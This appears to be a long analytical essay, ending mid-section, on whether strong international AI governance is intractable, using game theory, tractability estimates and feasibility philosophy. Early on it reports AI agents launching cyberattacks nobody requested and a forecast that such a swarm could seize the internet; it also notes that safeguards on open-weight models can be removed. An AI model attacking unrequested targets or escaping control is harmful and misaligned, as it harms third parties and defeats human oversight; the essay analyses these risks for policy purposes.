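# Is strong AI governance intractable? How to judge hard problems of global coordination

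## The question and the ideas needed to discuss it

International AI governance means the rules, agreements and organisations through which states try to steer how artificial intelligence is built and used beyond their own borders. Most of the debate is about frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. Many people who think that frontier AI needs international rules also think that the world cannot get them. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a research paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) want global rules but judge that present conditions make cooperation "near impossible". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, wants democracies to coordinate with authoritarian governments, but only "to the extent this is possible". Others are more willing to try. In July 2026,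 according to the Washington think tank IFP, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, meaning to control how fast AI takes over the work of improving AI.

*America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow down alone, observes that people who know how hard and slow global coordination is might not try at all, though the essay doubts that such coordination is needed. Not trying would be sensible if the problem were intractable, meaning that any realistic increase in effort would achieve so little that the effort would be better used elsewhere. It would be a serious mistake if the problem were merely hard, meaning that success would take a lot of effort and remain uncertain, but more effort would make it more likely.

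### Why the question crosses borders

A government can regulate the AI companies on its own soil, but it has much less control over companies abroad, whose systems can still harm its citizens. The clearest example is software that spreads over the internet. Amodei describes the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) launched cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, causing minimal damage. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers, at a possible cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. This forecast could easily be wrong about the scale or date, but even a much smaller incident would cross borders.

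Open-weight models raise the same difficulty in a more mundane and immediate form. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make a model work, so anyone can download and run it. The Beijing company Z.ai released one such model, GLM-5.2, in June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that the model refused none of the ten tasks it was given that involved building attacks on flawed software. People who run an open-weight model on their own machines can also get around any safeguards it has, and a regulator in Paris or Washington cannot recall their copies.

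Competition is the other reason. A national rule slows the companies under it but not their foreign rivals. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* takes this argument as a starting point.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Measurements from 2026 are similar. In April, CAISI put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. GLM-5.2, released in June, roughly matched a model OpenAI had released six months earlier, in December. Barry found that GLM-5.2's successor was six to seven months behind on cyber skills alone (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

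*US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reports a very different and prominent figure from Bloomberg Intelligence, which put the best Chinese models just 3 per cent behind in October. That figure compares scores on a single benchmark, 81.1 against 83.4, and scores bunch together on any test that the top models have nearly mastered. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 got 98.6 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 99.5 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but only 41.7 against 80.1 on rewriting software tools in a different programming language. Time behind is probably the better measure for judging a race. Even so, nobody seems to know how many months ahead the United States would have to be before it felt comfortable slowing down. Qian asked people in Washington and got no clear answer.

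Two countries therefore have most of the power to make or wreck an agreement. Within them, companies matter as much as government ministries. Chatham House notes that private firms make the most important decisions about AI development, except in China's state-directed laboratories.

### What makes an institution strong

A strong institution is a body or treaty system that can set rules, check whether its members follow them, and penalise those that don't, even powerful ones. Many organisations can write rules and some can inspect, but penalising powerful members is harder, because the penalty has to be something a large state would rather avoid. The institution also needs money, skilled staff, and some power to revise its own rules, since limits written for this year's AI models may not suit next year's.

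Existing bodies fall well short on resources. According to Chatham House, the EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which is less than the major laboratories spend in a week. Industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 at $527 billion. A regulator doesn't need to be as rich as the companies it oversees, but it does need enough computing power and expertise to test a model itself. Most agencies now rely on what developers report or on access that developers grant voluntarily. The United Nations also has a procedural problem, because it works by consensus, which tends to weaken any text to what the least willing member will accept.

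Not every proposal for AI aims at strength in this sense. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, sorts 49 proposals for new bodies into seven kinds:

- scientific panels that establish what experts agree on, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate
- forums in which states seek political agreement and set norms, such as the G7 and G20
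- bodies that coordinate national policy and regulation
- bodies that enforce standards or restrictions
- bodies that stabilise a situation or respond to emergencies
- joint international research projects
- bodies that distribute the benefits of AI, or access to it

Only a body that enforces limits could meet the full definition, though the others can supply parts of what it needs. A scientific panel can help even though it doesn't punish anyone, because states that cannot agree on the danger are unlikely to agree on a limit. The UN already has a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which correspond to the first two entries on the list. Even a good panel may take time to earn authority. The review cites the objection that almost two decades of international scientific assessments came before the IPCC. One organisation can also combine several functions. The International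 Atomic Energy Agency, for example, both promotes and inspects civilian nuclear power. States can also act without creating new bodies. The review points out that they have lately preferred to extend existing institutions, and that the United States has moved from treaties towards non-binding agreements.

### Three games that states might be playing

Whether a state would accept limits depends partly on what it expects other states to do. In a coordination problem, each party's best choice depends on what the others do, so all may end up worse off than they need to be. Three small models from game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, help sort out arguments about AI. In each model, two states, A and B, choose either to restrain their AI development or to race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, and higher is better. The numbers are illustrative,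 but their order determines which game it is, and their sizes affect the thresholds.

The **stag hunt** is named after a story by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Joint restraint is the best outcome for both states, bringing each of them 4, and neither gains by breaking away, since racing alone brings 3. But a state that holds back alone gets 0, so a nervous state may race to be safe. Suppose A thinks B will hold back with probability *q*. Holding back then gives A an average of 4*q*, while racing gives 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or *q* + 2. Holding back is better only when *q* is above two-thirds. So two governments that both want joint restraint will still race if each thinks the other only 60 per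 cent likely to hold back.

Reassurance helps here. If A could detect that B was racing early enough to catch up, restraining alone might be worth 1 to A instead of 0, and the confidence A needs that B will restrain would drop from two-thirds to one-half.

In the **prisoner's dilemma**, named after two suspects who can each gain by informing on the other, both players are tempted to cheat.

| | B restrains | B races |
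|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, so each gets 1 when both could have had 3. Trust doesn't solve the problem, because the surer a state is that its rival will hold back, the more it expects to gain by racing.

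This game does not strictly fit the definition of a coordination problem, since each side's best choice is the same whatever the other does, but an institution can turn it into one. Suppose a treaty body catches a state racing alone with probability *p* and then imposes a penalty *c*. Racing alone is then worth 5 − *pc*, which falls below 3 once *pc* exceeds 2. With a penalty of 4, the inspectors must catch cheats more than half the time. If they catch them three times in four, racing alone is worth 2, and the payoffs run in the same order as in the stag hunt: joint restraint first, then racing alone, then a joint race, then restraining alone. The expected penalty is *p* times *c*, so a treaty that lacks either inspectors or penalties changes nothing.

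**Deadlock** looks similar on paper. The table below is the prisoner's dilemma with the values of joint restraint and a joint race exchanged.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 1, 1 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

Now both states prefer a joint race to joint restraint, and even perfect inspection would not help, because neither wants an agreement to restrain itself. A government might have these preferences if it thought the dangers of AI were small and the gains from speed large, or if it expected to win. One such government is enough to cause a race. If a state with deadlock payoffs faces a state with stag hunt payoffs, the deadlock state races whatever the other does. The stag hunt state sees this and races too, because it gets 2 by racing and would get 0 by holding back, although it would prefer the 4 it gets from joint restraint.

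Escaping deadlock requires changing what a government wants, either through evidence of danger or by offering something in exchange. In the table, an inducement worth more than 2 to each state would make joint restraint more attractive than a joint race. If it were worth between 2 and 4, however, each state would still do better by cheating, so the deadlock would become a prisoner's dilemma and the states would then need inspectors.

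Real governments have more than two options, and the people within a government may disagree. Leaders also act on the payoffs they expect, which may be mistaken. Someone who expects the winner of the race to gain a lasting advantage over every rival will assign a high payoff to racing alone, while someone who expects a hastily built system to escape its makers will assign a low one, because the winner would suffer with everyone else. People who disagree about whether AI can be governed often disagree, without quite noticing, about which payoff table describes the United States and China.

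People take three positions on the question. Some think that no institution strong enough to govern advanced AI can be built before the systems it would have to govern, so work towards one is largely wasted. Others think that building such an institution is hard but achievable, because effort can overcome the main obstacles. A third group thinks that only narrower steps are realistic, such as national laws, deals among a few states, or rules that follow a crisis. Chatham House thinks rapid progress may become politically feasible after a crisis.

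## How to measure whether a problem is hard or intractable

Whether a problem is hard or intractable depends on how much more of it people could solve by putting in more effort. Foundations and charities that have to choose between very different causes, such as malaria and nuclear war, have a method for estimating this. The funder Coefficient Giving devised it, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* puts it into numbers. (80,000 Hours is a charity that advises people who want careers that do good.) The method splits the good that an extra dollar does into three factors:

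- importance: the value gained for each per cent of the problem solved
- tractability: the per cent of the problem solved for each per cent added to the resources
- neglectedness: the per cent that an extra dollar adds to the resources

Multiplying the three gives the figure a donor wants, because the middle terms cancel:

(value ÷ % solved) × (% solved ÷ % more resources) × (% more resources ÷ extra dollar) = value ÷ extra dollar

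Suppose that solving a problem completely would be worth $10 billion, that the world spends $100 million a year on it, and that doubling this budget would solve 10 per cent of it. An extra $1 million increases the budget by 1 per cent, which solves about 0.1 per cent of the problem. Since each per cent of the problem is worth $100 million, the extra $1 million produces about $10 million of value, or $10 for each dollar.

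Suppose each dollar spent on a problem brings $10 of value. If the problem were ten times less tractable, each dollar would bring only $1, and the money would probably do more good elsewhere. But if it were also a hundred times more important, each dollar would bring $100. So low tractability alone doesn't show that effort would be better used on something else. People who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe may reasonably work on governing it even if they expect little progress.

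80,000 Hours scores tractability by estimating what fraction of the remaining problem would be solved if direct effort doubled. The scale runs from 100 per cent down to 0.01 per cent. A 10 per cent chance of solving the whole problem counts the same as being certain to solve a tenth of it. The tractability of a treaty that either comes into force or doesn't is therefore the number of percentage points that doubling the effort would add to its chances. 80,000 Hours considers tractability the hardest of its three factors to score because it requires forecasts, and relies on expert judgement where a solution would need new methods.

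The score also depends on how people define the problem, and 80,000 Hours warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to look better than a broad one. Binding worldwide limits on every dangerous AI system would be much harder to get than an agreement between the United States and China to report serious accidents to each other. Someone who calls AI governance intractable and someone who calls it merely hard may be thinking of different problems, and may agree on how hard each one is.

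### Why most problems may be about equally tractable

Thomas Kwa thinks people are too quick to call problems intractable. Kwa's *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) starts from a common exchange in which one person says that cause A is 300 times bigger than cause B, and another replies that A might also be 100 times less tractable. Kwa argues that this reply is a very strong claim, even though it sounds cautious.

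The argument assumes logarithmic returns, meaning each doubling of resources solves about the same share of a problem. Going from $1 million to $2 million achieves as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. If *u*(*R*) is the share of the problem that resources *R* would solve, tractability is *R* times the slope of *u* at *R*. When *u* grows with the logarithm of *R*, the slope is proportional to 1/*R*, so tractability stays constant.

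Kwa takes as a baseline that each doubling of resources solves 10 per cent of a problem. If a problem is ten times less tractable, each doubling solves 1 per cent, so solving 10 per cent takes ten doublings, or 1,024 times the original resources. Kwa thinks a thousandfold increase would solve more than 10 per cent of most problems that are solvable at all, and gives as examples founding a colony on Mars and proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was unsolved when Kwa wrote. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would be solved after one doubling, and important problems that easy seldom stay neglected. Most problems that people bother to analyse should therefore be between ten times less and ten times more tractable than the baseline, a hundredfold range. The 80,000 Hours scale allows for a ten-thousandfold range.

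By this measure, calling AI governance "intractable" is a strong claim. Ten doublings of the £50 million a year that Britain gave its AI Safety Institute would come to about £51 billion a year, still far below the capital spending of the largest cloud companies. It is hard to believe that spending that much on inspectors, monitoring technology and diplomacy would raise the chance of a working agreement by less than ten percentage points. But money is only one of the resources needed, and nobody can use it to double a president's attention or the trust between two governments.

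Kwa allows three exceptions. First, returns may be far from logarithmic. When hauling away a heap of rubbish, for instance, each load costs about the same, so a dollar does as much good late as early. Second, some problems may be impossible in principle, as teleportation would be if the laws of physics forbade it. Third, some problems have no plan of attack. Kwa quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who recalled that nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because nobody knew how to begin, even though success would have brought a Nobel Prize.

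No law of physics stops governments from limiting AI, so anyone who claims it is impossible would have to show a more specific obstacle, such as that developers could always hide a dangerous training run from inspectors. A lack of any plan is a more serious worry. People have proposed many designs for new international bodies, but a design is a plan only if someone can also name the steps that would lead the US and China to adopt it.

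Readers of Kwa's essay raised other doubts. One was that neglect may be a bad sign, because a cause with no organisations working on it has nowhere to spend new money, and some hidden barrier may explain why none exist. Another commenter cited Luke Muehlhauser, a grant-maker in AI governance, who reportedly thought almost all the AI governance projects he looked into were as likely to do harm as good. If that is right, doubling the funding could change a good deal and still produce close to zero expected progress. The remedy would be research into which projects help, which would also need funding.

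Readers also disagreed about how much to infer from failure. They imagined a school student who has spent 100 hours on a mathematics problem without solving it. One view was that the student must have more than a 1 per cent chance of solving it in the next 100 hours, unless there is strong evidence against this, such as a great mathematician having tried and failed. The other was that the chance could easily be below 1 per cent if the student has run out of methods. The chance depends largely on whether the student can learn new material. Diplomats can, since new monitoring technology may give them methods their predecessors lacked.

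### Institutions that work only past a threshold

The assumption of logarithmic returns fits some institutions poorly. An inspectorate that can visit only half the world's large data centres leaves cheats free to use the other half, and a treaty between two rivals achieves little if only one of them signs. In such cases, returns may be tiny for a long time and then become very large.

Suppose people who put effort *R* into building an institution succeed with probability 1/(1 + (*R*₀/*R*)²), where *R*₀ is the effort that would give them an even chance.

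| Doubling of effort | Chance before | Chance after | Percentage points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R*₀/16 to *R*₀/8 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 1 |
| *R*₀/8 to *R*₀/4 | 1.5% | 5.9% | 4 |
| *R*₀/4 to *R*₀/2 | 5.9% | 20% | 14 |
| *R*₀/2 to *R*₀ | 20% | 50% | 30 |
| *R*₀ to 2*R*₀ | 50% | 80% | 30 |
| 2*R*₀ to 4*R*₀ | 80% | 94% | 14 |

A small group that doubles its effort from *R*₀/16 adds about one percentage point to the chance of success, roughly a tenth of Kwa's baseline. Governments working on the same institution that double their effort from *R*₀/2 add 30 points, three times the baseline. The later doubling uses eight times as much effort and adds 26 times as much to the chance of success, so the early work is less productive per unit of effort, unless it persuades others to join.

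The table also shows why a single doubling can be a misleading test. Multiplying effort by 16, from *R*₀/16 to *R*₀, raises the chance of success from almost zero to one in two. Whether the problem is intractable at *R*₀/16 therefore depends on whether effort can realistically grow that much. It might in a field with a few hundred staff, but probably not on a problem to which governments already devote much of their diplomatic effort.

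All this supposes that people know where the threshold is. For a new kind of institution they usually don't, and this ignorance brings the logarithmic pattern back. Owen Cotton-Barratt made the argument in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford. The essay treats a problem as having a difficulty *D*. Spending less than *D* achieves nothing, and spending *D* solves the whole problem. Someone who doesn't know even roughly how large *D* is should spread their belief about evenly over its possible orders of magnitude. If *D* lies somewhere between *x* and *y*, the chance of success by the time spending reaches *z* is then

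log(*z*/*x*) ÷ log(*y*/*x*).

Suppose *y* is 1,024 times *x*, so the range covers ten doublings. Each doubling of *z* adds log 2 ÷ log 1,024, which is exactly one-tenth. The expected gain from each doubling is therefore Kwa's baseline of 10 per cent, even though the threshold is perfectly sharp. If *R*₀ is equally likely to lie anywhere in a wide range, the gradual curve in the table gives nearly the same result except near the ends of that range. Kwa uses the same reasoning in a reply to a reader to explain why logarithmic returns are so common.

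Cotton-Barratt suggests that this applies when there is no tenfold range in which someone is more than 30 per cent sure the difficulty lies. The ten-doubling example narrowly misses this standard, since any tenfold range within it holds 33 per cent of the probability. The essay is about one-off problems that have no good set of similar past cases, and it mentions political lobbying as a possible example. Creating a strong AI institution seems to fit, because few people could defend a confident estimate of the effort it would take, even to the nearest factor of ten.

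In this model, past failures can raise the chance that the next doubling succeeds. If the first five of the ten doublings fail, the remaining five share all the probability, and the next one has a 20 per cent chance of success instead of 10. This assumes that the problem has a solution within the range. Suppose instead that there was a 50 per cent chance from the start that the problem was impossible, so that each doubling had a 5 per cent chance of success. After five failures, the chance that the problem is impossible rises to 67 per cent, but the chance that the next doubling succeeds also rises, to nearly 7 per cent. A long record of failure can thus be good evidence that a goal is out of reach without making the next attempt any less worthwhile. This result depends on the difficulty having an upper limit. Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, a long-tailed curve with no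 upper limit, under which the next doubling has the same chance of success however many have failed.

People who know something about a problem should use that knowledge to judge how tractable it is. Commenting on Kwa's essay, Cotton-Barratt called logarithmic returns an "ignorance prior", meaning a starting point for someone with no better information. He gave the COVID-19 vaccine as a case where better information was available. Raising spending on it from $1 million to $2 million could not have made an appreciable difference, because neither sum would pay for distributing doses to billions of people, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have. An AI inspectorate also has a known minimum, since it needs specialists, computing power and access to sites in at least two rival countries. Below that minimum, doubling the resources adds very little directly, and the case for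 small efforts rests on the larger efforts they might bring about.

Parts of AI governance are separate tasks, such as writing test standards, tracking chips and setting up channels for reporting accidents, which can succeed or fail one by one. Cotton-Barratt argues in a companion essay that any field made up of many dissimilar problems should show roughly logarithmic returns in results, because people solve the easy and valuable problems first. The essay counts lobbying for a range of related policy changes as such a field, but its evidence comes mostly from other fields, such as drug development, where the number of new drugs approved in the United States each year has stayed about level while research spending has grown exponentially. Returns may be better than logarithmic when a field is young and worse when it is old. One study of scientific fields found that the number of first-rate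 contributors grew with the square root of the total number of contributors in new fields and with its logarithm in mature ones. If this pattern holds for AI governance, which is young, extra effort on the separate tasks may achieve more than Kwa's baseline suggests.

### What governments can do and what they will do

So far, "effort" has mostly meant money and staff. But the main obstacle to an AI agreement may be that governments don't want one, and political philosophers disagree about whether unwillingness to do something makes it infeasible.

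In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011), David Estlund separates what people can't do from what they won't do. He counts a person as able to do something if they would tend to succeed if they tried and didn't give up. Someone may happen to draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack, but nobody is able to do it in this sense, because trying doesn't make it likely. A man who is too uncaring ever to help his neighbour is still able to help. Estlund accepts that inability cancels a duty but denies that unwillingness does. By this standard, a government that could limit dangerous AI but refuses to can still be blamed.

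That doesn't make a treaty worth working for. Estlund grants in the same article that an institutional proposal is "worthless" if it ignores how people will actually behave. Estlund's *Precis of Utopophobia* (2020) repeats that the argument defends high standards of justice, not practical proposals.

Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, propose that an action is feasible when it has a reasonable probability of success given that the agent tries. They want a definition that could guide action. They reject bare possibility as too weak a test, because a person with no medical training might, by some miracle, perform a successful brain operation. They also reject likelihood as too strict, because a lazy father could go to watch his daughter play hockey on Saturday even though he will almost certainly stay in bed. They count governments and companies as agents,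 so the test also applies to treaties.

Feasibility can be binary or a matter of degree. *Political Feasibility* (Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, 2012) offers a test for each, and *Feasibility Four Ways* (Hamlin, 2017) sets out both. An outcome passes the binary test if bringing it about would break no hard constraint, such as a law of logic or nature. The graded test compares how probable two outcomes are if the relevant agent tries to bring them about, given soft constraints such as the economy, existing institutions and culture, which make success less likely but not impossible. Very few political proposals break a law of nature, so the binary test excludes almost nothing, which is why *Understanding Political Feasibility* (Lawford-Smith) recommends the graded test. Lawford-Smith also distinguishes feasible from easy. A man who gives all his time and money to staging his wife's favourite opera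 does something feasible but very hard.

The same article adds that feasibility depends on who is acting. An agent's own reluctance doesn't make an action less feasible, but the reluctance of others does. Kim Jong-un could easily let North Koreans leave the country, but Australia could hardly arrange to take them in, because that would depend on Kim. Similarly, limits on Chinese AI companies are quite feasible for the Chinese government, much less so for the US government, and even less so for a think tank in London. An American official and a campaigner who disagree about whether a treaty is feasible may each be right about what is feasible for them.

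Lawford-Smith counts a group as an agent only if it has a way to make decisions together, so it doesn't help to ask what "the world" could do. A fruit-pickers' union can harvest a vineyard, but the same number of strangers, most of them unwilling, can't. Rival governments without a joint procedure are closer to the strangers, and part of an AI institution's job would be to make them more like the union.

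Defining feasibility as success given that one tries leaves out the obstacles that stop people from trying, as Wiens objects in *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints*. Carey (2025), in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, answers that people need different versions of the idea for different purposes. They should ignore unwillingness when deciding whom to blame, but count it as an obstacle when deciding what to work on. Carey imagines campaigners against the death penalty who learn that voters care more about its cost than about human dignity. The voters could care more about dignity, and may deserve blame if they don't, but it would be a mistake to plan the campaign on the assumption that they will.

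For planning, the chance of success is the chance that the necessary governments make a serious attempt, multiplied by the chance that such an attempt works. Suppose, for illustration, that the first is 5 per cent and the second 60 per cent, which gives 3 per cent overall. A campaign that raised the first to 15 per cent would bring the total to 9 per cent, while technical research that raised the second to 80 per cent would bring it only to 4 per cent. In this example, governments' unwillingness is the main obstacle. But the two chances are linked, because governments are more likely to attempt something they expect to work. Research on inspection could therefore help mainly by making governments more willing to try, as better detection did in the stag hunt.

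### Five tests for an AI institution

Whether strong AI governance is intractable or merely hard depends on the answers to five questions. Would the parties want it? Could they verify compliance? Has anyone done anything similar? Is there enough time? Would a partial result be worth having?

Willingness comes first because in a deadlock there is no agreement for inspectors to verify. A general wish for safety isn't enough, because a government may want both joint restraint and a secure lead over its rival, and Hamlin points out that two things can each be feasible without being feasible together. Present unwillingness isn't conclusive either. Estlund notes that threats and incentives often overcome what looks like a fixed lack of motivation, so an assessment should estimate how far evidence, pressure or side payments could change what a government wants.

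Checking compliance matters most when each side would gain by cheating, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Technology changes what inspectors can do. Hamlin distinguishes what is feasible in principle from what is feasible with present knowledge, as with space flight, which was out of reach in the early twentieth century but routine by the end of it. Extra money probably has a more direct effect on this question than on the other four.

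A precedent reduces uncertainty about how much effort success would take. Carey describes a comparative use of feasibility, in which people call a proposal feasible because it is similar enough to something that has already worked. The success rates of past treaties can likewise provide a first estimate, if the treaties are similar enough. A missing precedent is weaker evidence than an existing one. As Lawford-Smith observes, people could once have asked whether ending slavery was feasible, and the answer turned out to be yes. They would have had little evidence at the time.

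A claim about feasibility also has to specify a time period, because an institution that is intractable over three years could be tractable over 30. Lawford-Smith defines an outcome as feasible only if some agent has an action available within the relevant period that could bring it about. In Cotton-Barratt's model, a deadline limits the number of doublings. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in ten doublings and there is time for only three, the chance of reaching it is 30 per cent, however much money might arrive later.

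Multiplying the probabilities of these four conditions gives the chance of meeting them all only if the conditions are independent, and they affect one another. Governments that can check an agreement are more willing to sign it, and willing governments negotiate faster. If each condition has a 60 per cent chance of being met, multiplying gives a 13 per cent chance of meeting all four. If the four always held or failed together, the chance would be 60 per cent. The true figure should lie somewhere between the two, so a long list of obstacles is weaker evidence of intractability than it looks.

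How much a low chance of full success matters depends on the value of a partial result. Some measures are useful on their own, such as a hotline for AI accidents, which would help even if no treaty followed. Others are good only as part of a package. Estlund discusses an example devised by the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, in which Professor Procrastinate ought to agree to review a book and then write the review, but would never write it after agreeing. Many people conclude that the professor should decline. Signing a treaty would be a similar mistake if the other side then raced in secret, because the side that kept the treaty would end up worse off than if neither had signed.

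## The case that strong international AI governance cannot be built in time

Many people who think strong AI governance is out of reach would still like to have it. One of them is Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who published *The Early Death of International AI Governance* on his blog, *Threading the Needle*, on 31 March 2025. The essay is about "a priori" governance, Leicht's term for treaties and bodies that governments set up before very powerful AI arrives. Leicht grants that national rules alone are unlikely to prevent many of the worst harms from advanced AI, but concludes that meaningful a priori governance is "nearly impossible".

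Leicht thinks advocates wrongly assume that some well-designed package could satisfy the great powers' competing interests, so they keep looking for one. If no package can satisfy those interests, better designs won't help. In terms of the three games, Leicht believes the great powers are close to deadlock.

### What each power would have to give up

The United States needs very little from other countries on AI, according to Leicht. American companies build most frontier models, and Washington controls much of the supply of advanced chips. Congress or the states could pass stricter rules without other countries' agreement. A government may also want a treaty so that its companies face the same rules everywhere, but Washington has no AI standard of its own to export and has preferred to fight foreign rules by threatening the countries that make them.

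Other countries could try to win American agreement by offering something else, such as military bases, intelligence or help with export controls. Leicht doubts this would work, because by 2025 Washington was refusing its allies even small concessions in return for their help. Some proposals are modelled on Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States founded with its allies during the space race. Leicht replies that Intelsat came from a doctrine of leading the free world, which Washington has since dropped.

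Wider bargains can also fail in more ways. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht described a technology pact that Britain and the United States announced in September 2025. By December, American negotiators had brought food safety standards into the talks, and the pact did not go well.

Leicht claims no expertise on what China wants, and argues instead from how other countries would react to a Chinese proposal. Washington would not join and would be suspicious of any country that did. Few smaller countries would risk that, because they depend on American chips and models.

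Verification would also put both powers' secrets at risk. Inspectors might need to see model weights and training methods, which each side most wants to keep from the other. China might have to account for smuggled chips. Even if developers only had to report how much computing power they had used, a rival would learn something from the reports. Most civilian standards never required countries to share secrets like these, so Leicht compares an AI treaty to disarmament, where agreements have been rarer and harder to enforce. Leicht accepts that researchers have made real progress on verification methods, but thinks governments this suspicious of each other would not trust the results.

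That leaves the middle powers. Britain started a series of summits on AI safety, but lost control of the agenda as more countries took an interest, and France then dropped safety as the theme. Leicht wrote in 2025 that middle powers had no leverage over the United States and China and knew less about AI than the governments they hoped to restrain. In the 2026 interview, Leicht was less pessimistic about their leverage, since European countries, Japan and South Korea make things that the AI supply chain can't easily do without. But Leicht wants them to use that position to secure access to frontier models, which would not slow anyone down.

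A year after Leicht's essay, a Chatham House paper reached much the same verdict. It judges enforceable agreements "politically untenable" for both countries at present, because the United States has no reason to bind its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and China cannot accept outsiders inspecting its model weights and training. The paper cites Leicht's work, and its reasoning is so similar that the two should probably count as one argument.

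### Governments that disagree about AI and keep changing their minds

A treaty also needs governments that take AI about equally seriously. Leicht thinks they don't, and cites their response to the "diffusion framework" that the Biden administration drew up shortly before leaving office. The framework sorted countries into three tiers and let only the first import advanced American AI chips without limit. It put India in the second tier and split the European Union's members between the first and second. Leicht argues that governments that understood the stakes would have bargained hard over their places, with threats, counter-offers and meetings between leaders. Leicht saw none of this and inferred that most foreign ministries were barely aware of what was happening in AI. The inference is reasonable but not certain, because a government might also have kept quiet in the hope that the next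 administration would drop the framework.

Leicht argues that even if every government agreed tomorrow, the agreement would not last until the negotiations ended. Many governments have yet to grasp what AI may do, and each time one of them does, its priorities change, so talks that begin with deepfakes and copyright may have to cover cyberweapons by the end.

Leicht's main evidence is the drafting of the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021 as a technical law about product safety. By Leicht's account, after AI became famous, officials began to see the Act as economic policy with some bearing on security, so compromises that had made sense for consumer protection lost their value. AI also began to matter to voters. Decisions therefore moved up from specialists in ministries to ministers and heads of government, who had little reason to trust bargains their juniors had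 struck with other priorities in mind. The negotiators had to revise the Act's structure, and the Act almost failed. Chatham House adds that France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken its requirements for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as chatbots.

The example supports Leicht more than it first appears to, because the EU has courts, a parliament and majority voting, and the United States and China share none of these. The example is also awkward for the argument, because shifting priorities delayed and weakened the Act but did not stop it from passing in 2024.

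A rough calculation shows why the length of negotiations matters. Suppose that each year there is a 50 per cent chance that at least one indispensable government changes its basic view of AI, and that the talks start again whenever this happens. Talks that need three years would then have a 12.5 per cent chance of finishing before the first such change, compared with 71 per cent for talks that need six months. This is largely why Leicht would focus on narrow agreements that leaders could sign quickly in response to events.

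The second assumption is weaker, because a government that rethinks AI out of fear may want a treaty more than before. Leicht was not counting on this in 2025, because policymakers seemed to be getting used to rapid progress, which made a sudden awakening less likely.

### A prize too large to give up

Neither American nor Soviet leaders expected to gain from a nuclear war, since the side that struck first would still suffer devastating retaliation. Many people think the AI race is different, because the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, might be able to disarm its rivals before they could retaliate. A government that believes this has a strong incentive to break any agreement, and reason to suspect that its rival will do so first.

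The prisoner's dilemma shows how much harder this makes an inspector's job. In the earlier version, inspectors had to catch cheats more than half the time to make cheating unattractive. If undetected racing is worth 20 instead of 5, because the winner gains lasting dominance, and a cheat who is caught still gets 1, inspectors must catch cheats about nine times in ten. They must also catch them before they finish, since a penalty means little to a state that has already won.

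Many people who fear AI think this prize is an illusion, because the winner could lose control of what it had built. Pessimists about treaties can agree and still expect a race for as long as governments believe in the prize, and there is no scientific consensus that would change governments' minds. Several hundred scientists and other public figures have called AI an extinction risk, while many others with similar credentials disagree. Even a consensus may not be enough. Scientists largely agreed about climate change after decades of evidence, and most governments still did less than the evidence called for. With AI, there might be no conclusive evidence until the catastrophe happens.

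The comparison with climate probably makes the outlook seem worse than it is. Climate scientists do not generally predict human extinction, and the damage from warming comes slowly and falls largely on other people. Leaders who thought AI might kill their own citizens within a few years would have stronger reasons to act. An agreement between two governments requires convincing a fairly small number of officials, not every computer scientist, and an accident well short of catastrophe might convince them.

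### Treaties without a police force

In his April 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, puts his hope in law. He opens with a remark by the humorist P. J. O'Rourke that taxes ultimately depend on a gun to somebody's head. The obvious difficulty for an international law on AI is that nobody is in a position to force the United States or China to obey it.

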